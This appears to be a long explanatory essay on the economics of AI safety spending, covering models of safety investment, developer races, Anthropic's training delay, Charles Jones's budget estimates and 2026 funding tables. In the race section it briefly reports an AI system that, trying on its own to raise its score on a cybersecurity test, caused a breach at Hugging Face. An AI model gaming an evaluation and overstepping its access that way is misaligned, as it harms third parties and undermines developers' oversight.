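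Trout argues that developers neglect extreme risks, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that extreme risks are the neglected part, but a change of wording is weak evidence for that. The reports are stronger evidence, though they predate the delays and new monitoring of 2026.

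### One developer and several client firms

Business customers gain from safety too, and they can pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells several competing firms access to its model. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each client over the fee. Next, each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the clients choose how much to sell. A client's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

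a + b/nᵝ

where n is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model. With perfect training the cost would be a. The second term is the penalty for imperfect training: b sets how large it is and β how quickly more data reduces it. Suppose that a is 100, b is 8 and β is 0.5. The cost is 108 when n is 1, 104 when n is 4, 102 when n is 16 and 101 when n is 64. Each halving of the penalty takes four times as much data, so at some point further training isn't worth its price.

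The provider's training helps every client, though it counts for less than data collected for a client's particular task. Each client adds whatever is needed to reach its safety target. If the target is 9 and the provider contributes 4, the client adds 5. If the provider contributes 6, the client adds only 3, and its product is no safer than before. The provider makes products safer only when its contribution exceeds the clients' target.

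Tsoy finds that competition generally leads clients to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Part of its gain is therefore their loss, which it ignores when deciding how much to invest. With five clients whose services are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical) and β still at 0.5, each client's target under Tsoy's formulas is about 76% above the level that is best for industry profit.

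If consumers' gains from the market also count, however, the target in this example is slightly too low, and it becomes too high only with eight or more clients. Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer, because each new client reduces the others' profits, which lowers their targets.

The provider may invest too little because it shares the gains with its clients. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider 30 and be worth 10 to each of five clients. The total gain would be 50, which is 20 more than the cost. But if the provider can get only half of each client's gain through the fee, it receives 25 and loses 5, so it doesn't do the training. The clients would be willing to cover the missing 5 together, but each one bargains separately, after the provider has decided. Part of their loss is the money they then spend on their own training, so underinvestment by the provider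 can be wasteful without making products less safe.

A subsidy to the provider could fix this, and Tsoy suggests paying for some of it with taxes on the companies that benefit. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment, but very strict ones can drive the provider out of the market or lead clients not to use AI.

All of this applies to everyday errors, since Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. He assumes that accidents grow in proportion to use, that more data reliably prevents them, and that client firms pay for them. The last assumption fits the travel agency well but not an epidemic, where most of the victims would never have dealt with the provider or its clients.

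### How far customers can keep developers careful

Customers already pay for reliability, as the bank in the earlier example does. Models still sometimes make up facts, and Trout argues that a company that solved this would gain a substantial advantage over its competitors. Some economists think that pressure from customers who can judge a product's safety can largely or even entirely replace product liability law. The evidence Trout reviews is mixed, but in some cases stronger liability had little or no effect on product safety.

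Customers can't always judge how safe an AI product is. Public tests measure how often chatbots make things up, but a business that builds a model into its operations may find the risks very hard to foresee. Warranties and insurance can help, because an insurer that will have to pay for mistakes has a reason to check the product first. Several companies were selling such cover by the end of 2025, though only for small and medium-sized losses.

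Customer pressure is much weaker against rare disasters. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. A developer without the safeguard has a 98% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, and a developer with it has a 99% chance. Their records will almost certainly look identical, so the careful developer has little evidence to show customers that its spending reduced the risk.

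Delay weakens the incentive further. Trout describes frontier developers as start-ups that may fear running out of money more than a lawsuit years away. This no longer fitted Anthropic by late 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. But shareholders can also press for quick results. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and have to keep offering better models to justify those valuations.

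AI models can harm people who aren't the developer's customers and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. For example, criminals might use a model to help shut down a hospital's computers, which would hurt its patients. That harm affects the developer's profits only if customers care about it, regulators step in or a court makes the developer pay.

### What liability would change

Liability adds more to a company's incentive to make AI safe when the victims are people who aren't its customers than when its customers already demand safety. Mills reports that President Trump and others who expect AI to be safe point to civil or criminal liability as the check on careless companies.

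In Tsoy's model, if a new law only moves part of the existing liability from the clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody invests more in safety. Making the provider liable for losses that nobody had to pay for before increases the incentive to invest if safety training can prevent most of those losses. If it can't, the new liability mainly reduces profits, and investment in safety may fall with them.

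Liability also can't cost a company's owners more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $20 billion. They would turn down a $50 billion safeguard that removed the risk, although society would be $50 billion better off. The victims might not even get the $2 trillion, since the company's value would probably collapse after the disaster. If a government is likely to rescue the company, the owners have even less to lose.

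Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No payment could compensate for the worst of these harms.

Compulsory insurance can strengthen a company's incentive to prevent damage that money could repair but the company couldn't pay for by itself. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Without insurance, its owners' expected loss is at most $500,000 a year. An insurer covering the full amount would have to charge at least $10 million a year but could cut the price to $5 million if the company halved the risk, so the company would have a reason to spend up to $5 million a year on halving it. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they can't pay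 for the damage, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. But a company whose insurer pays for everything has less reason to be careful unless the insurer checks its safeguards and adjusts the price.

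## Does competition between developers make the shortfall worse?

The example with ten developers left out competition, so a company that skipped the safety programme gained only the money it saved. Real developers compete to release stronger models first, so a company that moves money and staff from safety to capability research may also win business. Competition therefore gives developers a second reason to spend too little on safety. Most economic models of AI races predict this effect, but they differ on its size and on whether one careful company can reduce it.

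### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

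A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

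se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the answer is more than 1, teams take every precaution. When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

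| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.7 ahead runs a 30% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. Public information can therefore increase the risk, because a leader that learns a rival is close will reduce its safety.

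However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to build a dangerous military technology, adds that information can also make states compete less if it reveals that they are far apart in capability.

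### More companies, and bets that lose on average

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, if more firms share the same total budget, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

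In Tsoy's model of the travel agencies, competition made client firms invest more in safety because they lost sales after accidents. In this race, the reward goes to whoever finishes first, so competition makes developers invest less in safety. A real developer faces both pressures, because its customers punish everyday errors while the race discourages precautions against disasters that no customer has seen yet.

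Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a firm's rival is certain to launch if the firm doesn't, and any launch has a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm 1,000. Launching first brings a prize of 50. A firm that launches expects 50 − 100 = −50, and a firm that lets its rival launch expects −100. Both would be better off if neither launched, but each prefers to go first. If the catastrophe would cost each firm 10,000, the choice is between −950 and −1,000, so going first is still better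 by 50.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result in a more general model and calls it the cancellation effect. The expected loss is the same whichever player launches, so its size doesn't affect the decision to launch. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more of the launches bad bets without slowing the race. Tan concludes that small disasters won't slow developers down either, because they don't shrink the prize.

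That conclusion looks too strong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI system, trying on its own to raise its score on a cybersecurity test, caused a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The pause may have changed very little in the long run, but the incident did slow a leading developer for a while.

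The cancellation also depends on the rival launching whatever you do. Tan contrasts this case with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before the race whether to cooperate. In their model, restraint can last if the expected harm from misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of moving first. So the size of the danger matters if holding back can persuade the other side to hold back too.

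### When rivals can restrain each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and public preparation, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

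A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk from racing in one number, the effective hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the two numbers are the same. The outcome depends on where the effective hazard falls:

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
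| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

Pacing here means keeping the frontier level with the safety threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at g = 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint. Faster safety research therefore makes models safer and reduces what companies lose by waiting for it.

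Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so an agreement to pace wouldn't help because neither would want one. The public's gap from the ten-developer example appears here too, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but each has to trust the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces as well, both stay safe. If the rival never stops racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced all along. That small loss is enough to make the leader race. The middle range is still more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma to which Axios compares the developers' position, since a firm that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing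 too.

Secrecy makes this trust harder to maintain. Developers use new models internally before they release them, and a rival may not learn of a breakthrough until the release. With a delay of L, a firm that secretly races gets (1 − g)L ahead before its rival can respond. In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if L is short enough. With the same values as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.2 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.7, and about 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that firms can tolerate more secrecy when the hazard is higher.

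This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm tempted to cheat has to expect its rival to start racing. Real developers make many decisions over several years, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, although a final sprint might look more like the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

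### What speed does to danger in Gan's model

These models show the direction of competition's effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify that effect. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the main scenario, each developer uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Total compute doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up research more. As a result, developers at full speed take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and about 3 months to cover the rest.

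Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard, meaning the risk of catastrophe per month, is

λ = (h + kv)e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from using a model at the current level of capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and k is the danger that each step up adds because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Both h and k depend on the model's capability. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

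The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Slowing down affects this total because developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spend longer at each level, exposed to h. Delay helps only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, and it would make things worse if nobody learned anything about safety.

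### Why each developer wants to arrive first

Developers in Gan's model compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a developer's odds. In the main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

A month saved is worth 2.75% to a racing developer. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting its money sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The developer also takes account of the danger that its speed adds, but only a third of it, because each of the three sets its speed separately and their shared stake is at risk from all of them. It will accept another month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

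3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

The "3 ×" represents the externality, and the 2.5% represents the contest between developers. A limit on capability research that binds every developer removes both, because nobody gains ground on anyone else and the group as a whole counts all of the danger. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by just 0.25%.

Gan finds these outcomes when every developer spends 5% of its compute on safety:

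| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the fourth row almost stops capability research and relies on growth in compute for the remaining progress. The last row is less drastic and loses most of the benefit. Even so, one extra year cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

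Requiring more safety work is less effective if developers can still choose their speed. In Gan's model, making every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6% in a race, compared with 4.1% under a common rule. Racing developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, leaving none for customers. They have less reason to wait because, with less danger ahead, a month of delay protects them less. An agreement that audits safety without limiting speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, leaves this incentive in place.

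The race in the model would also slow if developers published every capability finding immediately. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger from the frontier they all shared. Developers would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case, because real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

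### How much rests on the assumptions

None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also took from it the judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk to about 40%, and used this to work out how much protection safety research provides. Gan assumed the growth of compute, the 5% safety share and the size of the prize.

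Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half of their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that competition causes developers to race this hard. Without the contest, though, the same developers would put in only 0.33% of their compute and the risk would be 12%, so something has to explain a share as high as half.

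How much of the added risk Gan attributes to competition depends on the order of the calculation. Removing competition first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each developer is first assumed to count all the danger it creates, removing competition closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%.

The case for a common rule weakens if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. Below a starting risk of about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, makes developers choose the assumed 50% share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but expects the risk during a full-speed takeoff to be higher than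 these general estimates.

The calculation also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, which is a real possibility because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest fixed, developers in a short takeoff race even harder.

The slow path also depends on compute. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever developers do, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over 69 months. Investors might not fund that growth if new AI models had almost stopped arriving. If compute grew more slowly, so little research would take even longer to reach the end.

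### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's main scenario, one company's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. Three developers at full speed create a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or about 0.46 each. If one slows to the 0.06% share, its part drops to 0.02. If the other two carried on as before, the total would still be 0.94, which means a 61% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's results, the rivals slow a little, from 50% to 35%, and the risk ends up at 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what a common rule would bring.

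| One developer's capability research | Rivals' response | Risk if only it slows | Risk if all do the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one company slows down, its rivals may not follow. Gan finds that when the companies start level, a small act of restraint by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to the University of Chicago article, in their model a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

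One company, Anthropic, has shown some restraint. It won't begin pretraining its next model until January 2027, at least six weeks later than it could have. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run probably has little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company may lose much less than six weeks of progress.

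Gan's figures imply that three more days of safety research would, on their own, reduce the later hazard by less than 1%. That figure undervalues the decision, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. The staff it moved could also keep producing safety research long after January. The delay's value depends mainly on what they achieve, which an estimate of days can't measure.

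Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

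In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait before using a new AI model would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk.

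A promise to slow down is also more useful if others can check it. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the company genuinely wanted to slow down. The later six-week delay is some evidence against his view, though it falls far short of a pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

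### Reasons not to slow down

A developer may need its lead to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A developer that pauses until others catch up loses time it could have used for safety work near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can let its rival catch up because both then slow down. Unless a developer has good reason to expect this, it may be wiser to keep its lead and use it later.

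The same argument applies between countries. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A domestic rule that stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 69 would cause a delay several times longer than that lead. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing to China.

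Leading developers can also try to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has pursued it from the beginning. It could work for practices that rivals can copy cheaply and that customers value. But by September 2026 Amodei had concluded that it wasn't enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. Voicing support is easy, so this is weak evidence that their companies will copy Anthropic's delay.

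Slower progress delays benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff, and if Amodei is right, many people would die waiting for cures. Almost anyone would accept that delay to cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But if the starting risk were 2%, the delay might well cause more deaths than it prevented. Gan's calculation can't show whether the delay is worthwhile, because it maximises the developers' combined payoff and counts neither the patients nor the public's losses in a catastrophe.

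A common rule could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention might mainly preserve incumbents' profits, and Gan acknowledges that rules on the pace of research raise questions for competition law. In Gan's model, two racing developers are safer than three, a result that companies could use to argue for fewer competitors. But the chance of catastrophe is still 53% with two racing developers, compared with 6% with three under a common rule. Limiting the pace therefore improves safety much more than limiting the number of companies, and it can leave room for new companies that follow the same rule.

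## How much should be spent on AI safety, and how much is?

Under Samuelson's condition, society should keep spending on AI safety until the last dollar produces a dollar of benefit, added up across everyone. To apply this, an economist needs a value for avoiding a catastrophe and an estimate of how much an extra dollar lowers the risk. Economists have a standard way to estimate the value, but there is almost no evidence on how much an extra dollar lowers the risk.

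### What avoiding the risk is worth

The best-known attempt to estimate how much should be spent is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts from the value American regulators place on preventing one death, which is roughly $10 million. Figures like this describe how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death.

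At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth this much to each person:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so the sum of $100,000 is more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP.

The calculation counts only Americans alive today, and a 1% risk is low compared with the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Jones also draws a comparison with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response, mostly by limiting economic activity. Jones argues only that a rich country will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of mass death, not that 4% was the right amount.

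### From a value to a budget

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk for certain. To turn it into a budget, Jones assumes that risk falls with spending like this:

δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φe^(−αx)

Here x is the share of GDP spent each year until the danger arrives, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the part of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that part. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk.

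So spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years, or one year's GDP in total, cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending twice as much cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending gets it below 0.5%.

The best budget then satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of GDP to spend, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. With consumption of about $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries a low guess of 0.01 for η, with a risk of 1%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the budget is a little under 1.8% of GDP.

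The full model gives much larger budgets:

| Case | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Risk with that budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
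| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, as with the 12.5% figure, because less money is enough. The yearly share is lower when the danger is further off because the cost is spread over more years.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the value for each assumption at random from a range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

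### A problem on the cost side

The baseline budget fails the cost-benefit test that Jones began with. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person.

The mismatch appears to come from the units. In the model, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but Jones compares the benefit with only one year of forgone consumption. Jones uses the same formulas in slides from August 2025. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the model justifies no spending in the baseline case or in most runs of the main simulation. The quick estimate falls from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

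Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, with the cost counted in full and the other baseline assumptions unchanged. At a risk of 5%, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's case for very large spending therefore still holds for someone as worried about AI as a typical AI researcher.

The case for spending is weaker for someone who puts the risk at 1%, although Jones told Gilson (2026) that even this would justify "economically large" action. At 1%, no spending is worthwhile unless spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the removable risk.

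### What the next billion dollars would do

All of these budgets depend on Jones's assumptions about how effective the spending is. For this reason, he marked the simple calculation as "incomplete so far" on one of the August slides.

The assumption is also an odd one to apply to real grants. It concerns what would happen if the United States spent an entire year's GDP, more than $30 trillion, on reducing the risk, and the formula uses it to calculate the effect of the first dollar. Nobody has spent close to $30 trillion on a research problem, and the effect of doing so has little bearing on what a laboratory could do with $1 billion.

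In the baseline case, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in nine million. Across 340 million Americans, that saves an expected 38 lives, worth about $380 million, which is less than the amount spent. If the same $1 billion paid for a safeguard that cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would save an expected 34,000 lives, worth $340 billion.

These two answers differ by a factor of about 900, and no evidence rules out either. Early spending may well be far more effective than Jones's formula implies, because a small field can start with its most promising ideas. Early spending may also achieve nothing if researchers are working on the wrong problems.

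Removing a 1% risk to every American is worth $34 trillion on Jones's figures, but very little can be inferred from this about the value of any particular grant. Advocates sometimes infer the value of their own project directly from the size of the danger. A funder needs to know how much the project would reduce the chance of catastrophe, compared with what would happen without it.

### Slowing down is a way of spending

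In Jones's model, spending means giving up consumption in any way that lowers the risk, including but not limited to research. Most of the 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was lost business. Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrower systems, such as those for medical research, as possible strategies for AI. So 1% of GDP shouldn't be read as a target for research grants.

Gan estimates how much service AI customers would lose under some of these options. In one, developers take compute from customers and use it for safety research, concentrated early in the takeoff. If customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

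Slowing capability research as well improves on this by less than one percentage point, in a scenario that caps the delay at 12 months. But each further unit of compute taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so with a large enough safety budget it becomes better to take compute from capability research. Like Gan's other results, these percentages are not forecasts.

Total spending is also hard to measure because the cost of slowing down doesn't appear in any budget. If Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run eventually cost it a quarter of six weeks' revenue, the company would have lost more from the delay than AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026.

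### What funders give

Grants for AI safety have grown quickly. They came to a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures, in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
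| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 |

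Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Much of the money depends on how AI companies fare (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*; Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

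The figures in the 2026 column are much less reliable than they look. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is an allocation for catastrophic risks, which include more than AI. Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum for everything it funds. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in the program that covers AI safety, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Manifund's table lists $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but its grants database lists $25 million.

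Manifund also warns that some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much.

Other grants are missing. For example, Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. Philanthropy will probably provide between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2026, up from the $566 million the table shows for 2025.

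### What governments and developers add

Public money is harder to add up, because governments announce it for several years at once and mix research with testing and policy advice. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into a new task force that became its AI safety institute. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has hired more than 100 technical staff.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety research for 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of this, so adding the two funders' spending together would count that $5 million twice. A newer programme, AI Forge, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on making AI reliable and controllable.

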